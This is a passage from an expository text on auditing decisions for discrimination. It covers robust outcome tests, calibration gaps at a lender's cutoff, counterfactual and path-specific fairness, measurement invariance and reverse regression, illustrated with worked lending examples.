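- **Group 2 is the less creditworthy group.** Above any given cutoff, its members repay no more often on average than group 1's, and a lower cutoff would only bring the average down. Group 2 therefore can't have the higher repayment rate.

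Either way, at least one of the two conditions fails, so if both hold, t₂ must be higher. The auditor doesn't need to know which group is more creditworthy. A more general version of the theorem covers amounts repaid and decision-makers who follow their cutoffs only loosely.

The test can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. In the *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel give an example in which one group's chances of repaying are much more spread out than the other's. The lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 38% of the more spread-out group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other group, of whom 62% repay. The test reports discrimination even though the lender applies the same cutoff to both groups.

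The earlier example with repayment rates of 95% and 99% also violates the assumption. Group 2 makes up half of the applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, none of those with a 95% chance and all of those with a 99% chance. The test is inconclusive in that example because the two groups have equal approval rates. But if only 400 of group 2's 1,000 applicants had a 99% chance of repaying, its approval rate would fall to 40%, and the test would indicate discrimination even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both groups.

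To see how often this happens in practice, Gaebler and Goel estimated the distribution of risk in four settings.

| Decision | Outcome predicted | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Online loans | default | about 130,000 applicants in August 2021 |
| Bail | re-arrest within two years | about 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida |
| Police searches | carrying a weapon | about 1.1 million New York stops in 2011 and 2012 |
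| Law school admissions | passing the bar exam | about 23,000 students who started in 1991 |

The researchers divided people into ten bands of estimated risk and compared Black people, then Hispanic people, with white people. In all four settings, the groups' shares rose or fell fairly steadily from band to band, with some exceptions. This evidence is encouraging but approximate. The lending data, for instance, recorded repayment only for people who had received loans, and the researchers had to guess race from names and addresses.

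They then used the estimated distributions to simulate decisions with many combinations of cutoffs. When the robust test reported discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group, even though the distributions didn't fit the assumption perfectly. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or against the group the simulated decision-maker favoured.

The tradeoff for this reliability is that the test is often inconclusive, especially when the groups' average risks are far apart, as in the law school data. It would be inconclusive for the lender that penalised discount shoppers, since group 2 had both the lower approval rate and the lower repayment rate. Auditors who can estimate individual risk well may learn more from risk-adjusted regression, which found a 20-point gap for that lender. The robust test also doesn't measure the size of a double standard.

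### California's police searches

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 California law enforcement agencies. Officers decide whether to search someone after a stop, so discrimination against a group means a lower cutoff for searching its members. The test indicates discrimination when officers search one group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

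Gaebler and Goel's test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 of the 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible in light of earlier research, and infra-marginality offers a simple explanation for the result.

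They couldn't check the assumption directly, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. Their support for it comes mainly from data on pedestrian stops in New York, whereas most of the California stops involved vehicles. The conclusion is more credible because it agrees with Grossman and colleagues' risk-adjusted results for California stops in the same year.

The test covers all of an agency's searches together, so it can detect a lower threshold for searching people in neighbourhoods where many Black people live. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide that difference.

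### When the decision-maker is a model

A lender's model gives every applicant a score, and the lender can tell the auditor the cutoff. The auditor can therefore find the marginal borrowers directly, without random assignment or assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution. Hull shows that the marginal test then becomes a comparison at a single score:

gap = P(Y = 1 | score = cutoff, A = 2) − P(Y = 1 | score = cutoff, A = 1)

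Computer scientists would call this a difference in calibration, meaning that the same score corresponds to different repayment rates in the two groups.

Suppose the score is a predicted chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone with at least 80%. Its records show the following:

| Score | Group 1 borrowers | Repaid | Group 2 borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 82% | 500 | 405 (81%) | 500 | 445 (89%) |
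| 82% to 90% | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |
| Above 90% | 2,500 | 2,375 (95%) | 500 | 475 (95%) |
| All borrowers | 4,000 | 3,650 (91%) | 2,000 | 1,820 (91%) |

The ordinary outcome test finds no difference because 91% of borrowers repaid in both groups. Just above the cutoff, however, group 2 repaid 8 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval about 4 to 12 points). The score is accurate for marginal applicants in group 1 but underestimates how likely those in group 2 are to repay. Group 2 applicants therefore need a true repayment chance of about 89% to get a loan, compared with 81% for group 1. The overall repayment rates are still equal because most of group 1's borrowers are very safe.

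The band above the cutoff has to be narrow. If the auditor used scores from 80% to 90%, the repayment rates would be 85% and 90%, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. A narrower band contains fewer borrowers, so the auditor should try several widths and report the number of borrowers in each. The comparison also assumes that the lender recorded repayment equally well for both groups.

Gaebler and Goel count such a gap as a double standard even if the lender didn't intend one. A model that doesn't receive A can easily produce such a gap. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) points out that systematic errors in such a model's risk estimates may favour one group. It proposes an outcome-based measure for loan prices, where there may be no single cutoff to examine.

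An auditor with access to the model also avoids much of the difficulty that Canay and colleagues identified. If the lender requires a higher score for larger loans or new customers, the auditor can read the rule and compare people at each cutoff separately. If staff can override the model, the auditor should exclude the overridden cases or test them as human decisions.

Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, raise a different objection, which applies to algorithms because people can learn how an algorithm works and adapt to it. Suppose an employer announces the score that applicants need on a skills test, and raising it encourages more people to train. If one group responds more strongly than the other, an employer with no preference between the groups may choose cutoffs at which their marginal applicants perform differently. A correct test would need to estimate how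 many people in each group change their behaviour when the cutoff moves, which is hard. But the employer in this example sets a separate cutoff for each group. A lender forbidden to use A can't do that, so it can't use this argument to explain away a gap like the one in the table.

Outcomes at the cutoff also don't reveal proxies. The postcode model approves only high earners in North, who all have the same score. In the factory case, approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, so the model passes. In the savings case, approved applicants in group 1 repay more often than those in group 2, so the model appears too generous to group 2, even though it approves group 2 only a quarter as often as group 1. The robust test is inconclusive in both cases. Detecting the proxy requires a coefficient-shift test.

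## Testing with a causal model of what would have been different

A causal model lets an auditor change the protected attribute together with everything it affects, such as the address of a family that landlords steered away from North.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a test. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if each person would have had the same chance of approval with a different A. For someone in group 2 with features x, this means

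P(D₁ = 1 | X = x, A = 2) = P(D₂ = 1 | X = x, A = 2)

D₁ is the decision a person would get if A were set to group 1, and D₂ is the decision the same person actually gets. The auditor needs structural equations, which state how each variable depends on its causes, and hidden background factors, U, which A does not affect.

### The three steps for one applicant

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 640, and the causal model says

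score = U − 40 × (group 2)

The bracket is 1 for people in group 2 and 0 for everyone else. U stands for everything else that affects the score. The lender has refused an applicant from group 2 who scored 620.

1. **Infer the background.** Since 620 = U − 40, this applicant's U is 660.
2. **Change A.** The auditor sets the applicant's group to 1, so the bracket becomes 0.
3. **Recompute everything A affects.** The score becomes 660, and the decision becomes an approval.

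The rule fails the test for everyone in group 2 who scored from 600 to 639, and for everyone in group 1 who scored from 640 to 679 and would have been refused in group 2. If the equation left some uncertainty about U, the auditor would repeat the last two steps for each plausible value and compare the chances of approval.

The lender could pass by adding 40 points to every score in group 2, which recovers U, but it would then need A as an input. Kusner and colleagues describe an imaginary car insurer that also needs the protected attribute to pass. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that group. A linear regression on both colour and race removes the overcharge, because it accounts for race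 when inferring aggression from car colour. The regression passes the test only because race has no effect on accidents in this example.

Conditional parity with the credit score as L gives the opposite verdict on both of the lender's rules:

| Rule | Conditional parity given the score | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a score of at least 640 | pass | fail |
| Add 40 points in group 2, then approve at least 640 | fail | pass |

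Conditional parity requires the same decision for two people who both scored 620, one from each group. In the causal model their backgrounds are 620 and 660, so counterfactual fairness allows different decisions. Only counterfactual fairness forbids A from affecting the decision through the score. Neither test's result depends on whether the 40 points reflect a real difference in ability to repay.

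### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. They assumed that race and sex affected the earlier grades and exam scores, so a fair predictor could not use either of those directly.

One fair predictor used a single inferred hidden factor, called knowledge. The other used residuals, meaning how far each student's grades and exam score were from the values that race and sex alone would predict.

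| Prediction based on | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Grades, exam, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and exam | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% and 6% larger than the most accurate predictor's. To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, the researchers assumed the knowledge model was true, simulated students with their actual and altered traits, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted both predictors' results. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model.

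This check shows how the ordinary predictors would behave if the knowledge model were right, but it doesn't test whether the model is right. Kusner and colleagues defend the approach as normal practice for studying causal methods. That is reasonable for introducing a definition, but an auditor who accuses a real law school would have to defend the model's equations.

### Judging each path separately

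The basic form of counterfactual fairness forbids effects that many people would accept. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if women at Berkeley chose their departments freely, an auditor could allow effects of sex on admission that come through that choice and test only for the others.

Nabi and Shpitser, and separately Chiappa, developed this approach, called path-specific fairness. The auditor changes A along the forbidden paths in the causal graph and keeps its actual value along the others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give the example of a college that accepts race influencing admissions through applicants' preparation, but not through their access to test coaching.

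*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) describes two starting points for deciding which paths from A to the decision are acceptable. A sceptical auditor objects to every path unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature that A affects in a way the auditor accepts. A benevolent auditor accepts every path unless it passes through a feature labelled as a proxy. "Proxy" here means only a feature that someone has judged improper, such as a name, and not every feature that carries information about A.

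Suppose that, for the applicant who scored 620, a lower income accounts for 20 of the 40 points, living in South for 15 and card spending for 5. Both auditors accept income and object to address, but nobody has classified card spending.

| Forbidden paths | Score without those effects | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All (counterfactual fairness) | 660 | approved |
| All except income (sceptical) | 640 | approved |
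| Address only (benevolent) | 635 | refused |
| None | 620 | refused |

The sceptical auditor finds that the lender wrongly refused this applicant, and the benevolent one doesn't. They disagree only about the 5 points from card spending. An auditor should therefore list every path and give a reason for accepting or rejecting it, instead of relying on a default.

Kilbertus and colleagues also show how to remove a proxy's influence. The lender could keep the address as an input and add 15 points for living in South, which cancels the address's effect on the credit score. Deleting the address from the inputs wouldn't remove that effect, because the credit score already includes it. The correction doesn't require A, so a lender forbidden to use A could still make it.

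*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a system meant to avoid the hard work of drawing every arrow in a causal graph. The user only has to divide features into admissible and inadmissible ones, and must defend that division but not a full set of equations. The system then adds or removes training records until the data satisfy a conditional independence that prevents a model from learning the forbidden influence. On the Adult census data, one version removed almost half of the discrimination, by the paper's measure, and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

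Plečko and Bareinboim's Standard Fairness Model sorts variables by causal role. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses this model to split a gap between groups into three effects. The direct effect goes straight from the protected attribute A to the decision, and the indirect effect goes through mediators such as income. The spurious effect comes from common causes, such as a region of birth that influences both a person's group and their credit score. Counterfactual fairness leaves out the spurious effect, because changing someone's group doesn't change where they were born.

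### Different causal models for the same records

Suppose the lender's records show average scores of 660 in group 1 and 620 in group 2, with the same symmetrical spread around each average. At least three causal models fit these records perfectly:

- **Constant effect:** belonging to group 2 lowers everyone's score by 40 points.
- **Shared cause:** group has no effect on the score, but an unrecorded region of birth influences both.
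- **Reversed ranks:** the people who would score highest in one group would score lowest in the other.

| Causal model | What a person scoring 650 in group 2 would score in group 1 | Approve at least 640 | Add 40 points in group 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effect | 690 | fail | pass |
| Shared cause | 650 | pass | fail |
| Reversed ranks | 630 | fail | fail |

More records of the same kind won't help the auditor choose. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that no test based only on the joint distribution of A, the features and the outcome can always determine whether a predictor discriminates along an unresolved path, even when the auditor knows that distribution and has chosen the resolving variables.

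If someone could assign people to groups at random, the shared-cause model would predict equal average scores, and the other two would predict a 40-point gap. But no experiment could distinguish a constant effect from reversed ranks, because we can never observe both of a person's scores. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary drug trial. Two models predict the same results across the population at every dose. But if a patient's health measures 5 on a dose of 4, it would have measured about 6.9 on a dose of 6 under one model and about 12.6 under the other.

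Hardly anyone would believe that ranks reverse completely, but discrimination might lower some people's scores by 100 points and not affect others' scores. Each person's scores in the two groups would then be imperfectly correlated, and the lender can't determine the correlation from its data. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1 means that about 14% of people would get a different decision in the other group, even after the lender adds 40 points in group 2.

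Kusner and colleagues acknowledged from the start that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable". De Lara proposes stating the untestable choice separately from the testable parts of the model, so that others can replace it and see what changes. An auditor following this proposal would report the verdict under several assumed correlations.

### Allowing for hidden causes

A sensitivity analysis can also allow for unrecorded causes. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) used the law school data again. They built a fair predictor by assuming that the unexplained parts of students' grades and exam scores were unrelated. They then assumed that a hidden cause linked the two, and calculated how much the predictions would change if a student's race were different.

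The predictor became less fair as the assumed link grew stronger, and its unfairness score rose sharply even for weak links. It still scored lower on unfairness than two ordinary predictors at every strength tested. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar pattern. However, the scores aren't directly comparable, because the fair predictor's score measures how much its predictions change with race, while the ordinary predictors' scores measure how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's. The method also assumes that each person's unexplained part stays the same when race changes, so it doesn't test for the imperfect correlation between a person's two scores.

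Schröder and colleagues drop that assumption and allow hidden causes on the direct, indirect and spurious paths. The auditor sets the maximum strength of the hidden causes, and the method returns the smallest and largest effects these could produce. Schröder and colleagues also train predictors to keep the largest possible effect small. The auditor still has to justify the chosen maximum, as in the sensitivity analysis for risk estimates.

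*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require a chosen strength. It searches for causal graphs that fit the data, discards those that contradict background knowledge, and samples many versions of the rest to produce a range for the effect. If an auditor used this on the lender and found that group membership might change approval rates by −2 to 15 percentage points, the auditor couldn't tell from the data whether group membership affects approvals.

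They applied the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Changing race to African-American had a positive spurious effect on the score, meaning that common causes of race and the score raised it. Changing age from young to old had a negative direct effect on it. An auditor who tested only for effects of race would have missed the racial difference in scores that comes from common causes.

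Simpler tests are fragile too. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined common measures of parity between groups on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the results. A causal audit at least makes its assumptions visible, though they may still be false.

### Whether race can be switched

Critics argue that the phrase "the same person with a different race" has no clear meaning. Race involves ancestry, appearance, family history, where people live and how others treat them. If these partly make up a person's race, nobody can change the race and keep everything else about the person the same. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann on the need to specify exactly what changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) mentions a similar argument by Kasirzadeh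 and Smart that some social categories may not allow such changes at all.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes. Each might be possible on its own, even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes how employers perceive race. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls the objection an "old favorite zombie" and says the difficulty of defining one overall change doesn't prevent race from being a cause.

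The reply works well for a loan officer who reacts to a name, but less well for a scoring model that never receives race, where the supposed effect of race may have built up over decades through housing, schools and jobs. The auditor can't tell from an equation with "−40" in it which of these would have been different. The auditor can reduce the problem by naming the change, such as "if landlords had not steered this family away from North". This claim is narrower than one about race as a whole, but people can gather evidence about it.

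### Whether it is just equal approval rates

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates in every group without controlling for other differences between the groups. If so, auditors could skip the causal model and compare approval rates.

They argue that a counterfactually fair decision must give equal approval rates across values of A, because it depends only on background factors that are unrelated to A. They also argue that any rule with equal approval rates is counterfactually fair. The rule's output can be declared to be the background factor, and changing A doesn't alter that factor.

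Silva accepts that a rule that passes the counterfactual test must have equal approval rates in a special case, where the decision uses only background factors unrelated to the protected attribute A and the auditor forbids every causal path from A to the decision. This gives the auditor a simple check, because unequal approval rates then prove that the rule fails. The check doesn't work in the shared-cause model, where a rule that approves applicants with scores of at least 640 produces unequal approval rates but still passes. It also doesn't work for path-specific fairness.

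The second half of the claim is wrong, because calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause. Adding 40 points in group 2 equalises the lender's approval rates under all three causal models, since the records are the same, but the rule passes only under the constant-effect model. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider an analyst who is free to build any causal model. Their theorem therefore shows that the rule would pass under some causal model, but an auditor needs to know whether it passes under the true one.

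They also ran experiments in which two simple methods for equalising predictions were more accurate, faster and fairer than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that one of the three only deleted the protected attribute, an approach the original authors had specifically argued against. The comparisons with the other two are more useful, and suggest that a lender should adopt a complicated causal predictor only if it beats a simple one.

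### Whether fairness requires it

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) gives the example of a government that issues driving licences based on how well people drive. A severe visual impairment makes people worse at driving, so a blind applicant would have received a different decision with good eyesight. The rule therefore fails the test of counterfactual fairness, even though almost everyone would call it fair.

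Beigang proposes allowing a protected trait to affect a prediction as much as it affects the real outcome, but no more. Suppose belonging to group 2 raises a person's actual chance of default by 5 percentage points. A model that raises the predicted chance by 4 points because of group membership would pass, and one that raises it by 8 would fail.

A path-specific test can also handle the licence example by accepting the path through driving ability. The two approaches differ more over loans. Beigang's rule and counterfactual fairness agree if ethnicity has no effect on creditworthiness, as Beigang assumes. But Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn people away, and those people then default more often. Beigang's rule would let the lender hold the effects of that prejudice against them, while counterfactual fairness would not.

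Silva accepts that if customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, the risk of failure is real and a loan may leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme risks with ordinary predictions, ranking the remaining applicants with counterfactually fair predictions, and using public funds or tax incentives to share the losses. The dispute is therefore partly about who should pay for discrimination that happened elsewhere, which no statistical test can settle. Beigang's rule faces the same technical difficulties, because the auditor needs a causal model to estimate how much A affects default.

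### When only a lottery passes

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of designing decisions around causal definitions of fairness. They simulated 100,000 college applicants and looked for the best admissions rule under each definition. For every definition they tried, another rule would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They then proved that for almost every possible population, any rule that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, has an alternative that everyone who values both goals would prefer.

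In one example, the only counterfactually fair rule was a lottery. Suppose a college sees only race and a test score, and any applicant might have had any score if their race had been different. Under a counterfactually fair rule, the highest chance of admission any applicant has must equal the average chance over all the scores that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the highest value only if all the values are the same, so everyone in the other group has the same chance. The same averaging then gives everyone in the first group that chance too.

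A rule other than a lottery can pass the test if group membership changes every score by the same amount. For example, if membership in group 2 lowers every score by exactly 40 points, cutoffs of 640 for group 1 and 600 for group 2 pass. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. With the correlation of 0.9 and a bell curve, a person could have had any score in the other group, so only a lottery would pass exactly.

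Silva answers such complaints by saying that counterfactual fairness only filters the information a predictor may use, and that institutions can add other goals. This doesn't rebut the theorem, which already covers rules designed for those goals within the constraint. A stronger reply is that the better alternatives may set different cutoffs by race. A lender that isn't allowed to use A can't choose such rules, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a better lawful option.

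The result is also less of a problem for an audit than for a design rule, because an auditor doesn't have to require a model to pass the test exactly. If nearly every useful model fails to some degree, the auditor should report how many decisions would change, through which causal paths, and under which causal assumptions.

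## When an allowed feature is measured differently across groups

An auditor who holds credit scores fixed assumes that a score of 620 means the same thing in both groups. Suppose the lender buys its scores from a bureau that records mortgage payments but not rent. If people in group 2 rent more often, the bureau misses many of their on-time payments, and they score lower than people in group 1 who are equally able to repay.

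Psychologists have long studied this problem in school and hiring tests. They call a score measurement invariant if people with the same true trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

P(X | Q, A) = P(X | Q)

Here X is the credit score and Q is true ability to repay. The condition allows the groups to differ in average ability, but it requires equally able people to have the same score, apart from luck, whichever group they belong to.

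Researchers usually test the condition with a one-factor model, in which a single hidden trait drives the score:

X = τ + λQ + ε

The intercept τ is the average score of people whose Q is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of Q, and the error ε is everything else that affects the score, such as a payment that a bank recorded late. Each group may have its own intercept, loading and amount of error, so the level of invariance depends on which of these are the same across groups.

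| Level | What is the same in both groups | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which features measure Q | how much the score rises with Q |
| Weak, or metric | also the loadings | the average score of equally able people |
| Strong, or scalar | also the intercepts | how noisy the scores are |
| Strict | also the error variances | only the groups' true abilities |

Meredith (1993) argues in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* that fair admissions, fair hiring and equal pay all require the strict level. Without it, unequal noise can give applicants with the same Q different chances of passing. Suppose a lender requires a score of 0, and two applicants both have a Q of 0.5. If the typical error is 0.5 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, the applicant from group 1 has an 84% chance of passing and the applicant from group 2 has a 69% chance. Errors could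 be larger for group 2 if the bureau has fewer records on that group.

### A noisy score and a shifted score

Noise and shift have opposite effects on an audit. Suppose Q has a standard deviation of 1 in each group and averages 0 in group 1 and −1 in group 2. The score equals Q plus an error with a variance of 0.25, so it is noisy, but it satisfies strict invariance. Its reliability, the share of its variance within a group that comes from Q, is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

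Now suppose the lender somehow learns each applicant's Q through long interviews and sets credit limits from it, adding $5,000 per unit of Q and ignoring group. The auditor has only the scores. A formula that Kelley published in 1927 gives the best estimate of Q from a score:

expected Q = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

Expected Q at a score of 0 is 0 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 2. A score of 0 is well above average for group 2, so it is more likely to overstate Q for the people in that group who get it. The auditor who controls for the score therefore finds that group 2's limits are $1,000 lower, even though the lender treats everyone alike.

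Collecting more data makes this false finding more likely. An ordinary significance test would wrongly detect discrimination about half the time with 50 applicants from each group, and about 98% of the time with 200 from each. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the gap at equal scores, but the auditor wants the gap at equal Q.

Raising the reliability to 0.9 would halve the false gap. But with several noisy controls, even the direction of the error is hard to predict. *Specification Bias in Causal Models with Fallible Indicators* (Patteson and Wolfle, 1981) shows this for a model of educational attainment.

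Now let the score also understate Q by 0.3 for everyone in group 2, perhaps because the bureau ignores rent. The difference in expected Q at equal scores becomes

reliability × shift − (1 − reliability) × difference in averages = 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04

The noise has hidden nearly all of the shift. Group 2's expected Q is now slightly higher, so the auditor finds that the group gets limits $200 higher.

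Correcting only for the noise would make this audit worse. An auditor who knows the reliability can divide the regression's weight on the score by 0.8, which removes the false gap when the score is noisy but not shifted. With the shifted score, the same correction produces a gap of $1,500 in group 2's favour, because the noise no longer offsets the shift.

In practice, a lender can't observe Q, and most would set limits from the score. Controlling for the score then leaves no gap, even though the shift lowers limits in group 2 by an average of $1,500 per person.

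### Why equal prediction and equal measurement conflict

Many auditors would check whether the score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score repay equally often in both groups. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this check to T. Anne Cleary's work in the 1960s.

Suppose each unit of Q adds 10 percentage points to the chance of repayment. With the score that is only noisy, group 2 repays 2 points less often than group 1 at equal scores, so the score fails Cleary's check. With the shifted score, group 2 repays 0.4 points more often. If about 90% of borrowers repay, an auditor would need about 88,000 borrowers from each group with the same score to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The check therefore rejects the score that scores equally able people alike and passes the one that understates group 2's ability.

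Roger Millsap proved a general version of this result in 1997. In the one-factor model, if groups differ in average Q, a score can't satisfy both measurement invariance and equal prediction except in special cases. In the lender's example, predictions are exactly equal only if the shift is 0.25. A score with no noise would be an exception, because it would need no shift to make predictions equal.

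Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, argue that anyone who has to choose between measurement and prediction should define bias by measurement. They point out that a test-maker could often make a test pass the prediction check by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. The result of a prediction check also depends on which outcome the researcher measures and when. The lender, for instance, could count missed payments after one year or defaults after five.

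But a lender could reasonably reply that it buys scores to predict repayment. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that predicting related outcomes is mainly evidence that a measurement is useful, not that it means what its name suggests. The shifted score is a useful forecast of repayment. An auditor who controls for it as "ability to repay" is claiming that it measures that ability, and its usefulness as a forecast can't support that claim.

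Wicherts and Millsap (2009) state part of the warning in their title, *The Absence of Underprediction Does Not Imply the Absence of Measurement Bias*. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, conclude more broadly that studies using only observed scores can't generally establish whether measurement bias is present. The lender's example also assumes that repayment depends on Q in the same way in both groups. If group 2's families have smaller savings to fall back on, that would also lower the group's repayment at equal scores, and the auditor couldn't separate this effect from the effect of noise.

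### An invariant score makes unequal mistakes

Borsboom and colleagues also prove that an invariant score will generally make different rates of mistakes in groups whose abilities differ. Suppose applicants need a score of at least 0, and call those with a Q of at least 0 "able". The assumed distributions give these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2, noisy score | Group 2, noisy score that is also 0.3 too low |
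|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who pass | 85% | 78% | 61% |
| Passing applicants who are able | 85% | 67% | 79% |
| Unable applicants who fail | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Failing applicants who are unable | 85% | 96% | 93% |

Without the shift, an applicant with a given Q has the same chance of passing in either group. But most of group 2's able applicants are just above the cutoff, where a little bad luck is enough to fail them, while many of group 1's are far above it.

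The shift does the most harm in the first row, where able applicants in group 2 lose 17 points. Yet it brings group 2's figure in the second row closer to group 1's, so an auditor who checks only whether accepted people from both groups turn out equally well would prefer the biased score. Lai and Zhang (2021) credit Millsap and Kwok with proposing this kind of calculation in 2004 to show how a measurement fault changes selection decisions.

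Borsboom and colleagues simulated accepting the top 5% or 25% of applicants, with the same difference of one standard deviation between groups. The share of suitable applicants who were accepted differed between groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share of accepted applicants who were suitable differed by up to 20 points. *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) corrected and generalised some of the 2008 results. The correction doesn't affect the table, because its figures follow directly from the example's assumptions.

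A more reliable score would reduce these differences, especially if it were more precise near the cutoff. But published reliability figures can be misleading. Borsboom and colleagues explain that people who apply to the same college tend to resemble one another, which lowers a test's reliability among them. If the lender's applicants were also alike, with a variance in Q of only 0.5 within each group, the score's reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. The auditor should therefore estimate reliability from the lender's own applicants.

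The lender could also make its estimates more accurate by applying Kelley's formula, which subtracts 0.2 from group 2's expected Q at every score. But this would use A against individual applicants, which the ban forbids.

### Reversing the regression in pay cases

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, statisticians and economists argued about noisy controls in studies of pay discrimination. The usual method, direct regression, tests whether men earn more than women with the same qualifications. Reverse regression tests whether men have lower qualifications than women with the same pay. If an employer underpays women, we would expect both to be true.

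Goldberger's *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (1984) describes Michael Birnbaum's reanalysis of 1976 salaries for 119 men and 153 women on the University of Illinois faculty. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary. The 1960 census shows a similar puzzle for race. Among men who had finished high school and gone no further, the median income was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for non-white men. Yet among men earning $4,000 to $5,000, the median schooling was 10.5 years for white men and 9.3 years for non-white men.

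Noise can produce both results without any discrimination. Suppose an employer pays people according to Q plus luck with a variance of 0.25, and the groups and score are as before. Group 2 earns 0.2 less on average than group 1 at equal scores, which looks like discrimination against it, but also scores 0.2 lower on average at equal pay, which looks like discrimination in its favour. Birnbaum (1985) shows more generally that women can earn less than men with the same measured qualifications even if the sexes receive equal pay for equal true quality.

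Birnbaum proposed that a claim of systematic discrimination must pass both tests. This rule protects fair employers but can also protect unfair ones. In the example, an employer who deducted 0.1 from everyone in group 2 would still seem to favour that group in the reverse regression. The deduction would have to exceed 0.25 before both tests showed bias against group 2.

Conway and Roberts (1983), in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, used data from a Chicago bank to argue for reversing the regression. In their direct regression, men earned about 16% more than women with the same education, experience and age. The reverse regression implied a gap of about 3%. The lower estimate favored employers, and Goldberger notes that some had already used reverse regression in court.

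Goldberger showed that the right method depends on how the measured qualifications relate to productivity, meaning the employer's own assessment of it.

| How qualifications relate to productivity | Direct regression | Reverse regression |
|---|---|---|
| They help determine it, along with other facts that don't differ between equally qualified men and women | correct | understates discrimination |
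| They are noisy signs of it | overstates discrimination | correct, if pay follows productivity exactly |
| Each is a noisy measure of a true qualification, and the true qualifications determine productivity | biased | biased |

The first two rows show Millsap's conflict again. Direct regression works when men and women with equal measured qualifications are equally productive on average, and reverse regression works when equally productive men and women have equal measured qualifications on average. An incomplete list of qualifications doesn't by itself justify reversing the regression, because the missing qualifications may be unrelated to sex among people whose listed qualifications are equal.

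Goldberger also proposed running a separate reverse regression on each qualification. If the qualifications are all noisy signs of the same productivity, the resulting estimates of discrimination should differ only by chance. The six estimates for the Chicago bank varied widely, but chance could explain the variation. This is weak support for Conway and Roberts, since only 37 of the employees were women. In a national survey of 4,542 people, the estimates for both sex and race differed by far more than chance could explain. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, then applied the check to faculty pay at a large university and got 11 inconsistent estimates.

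These failures undermine the reverse regressions, but the direct ones may also be biased. Conway and Roberts also argued that reverse regression measures something ethically important whatever the statistical model. A woman may well have a complaint if her male colleagues on the same pay are less qualified. But an auditor who raises that complaint should describe it as a difference in qualifications at equal pay, not as an estimate of how much the employer underpays women.

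### Testing invariance with several indicators

With only a credit score, an auditor can't distinguish a low score caused by low Q from one caused by biased measurement. If the lender also has each applicant's record of paying rent and average bank balance, the auditor can compare the score with these other indicators of Q.

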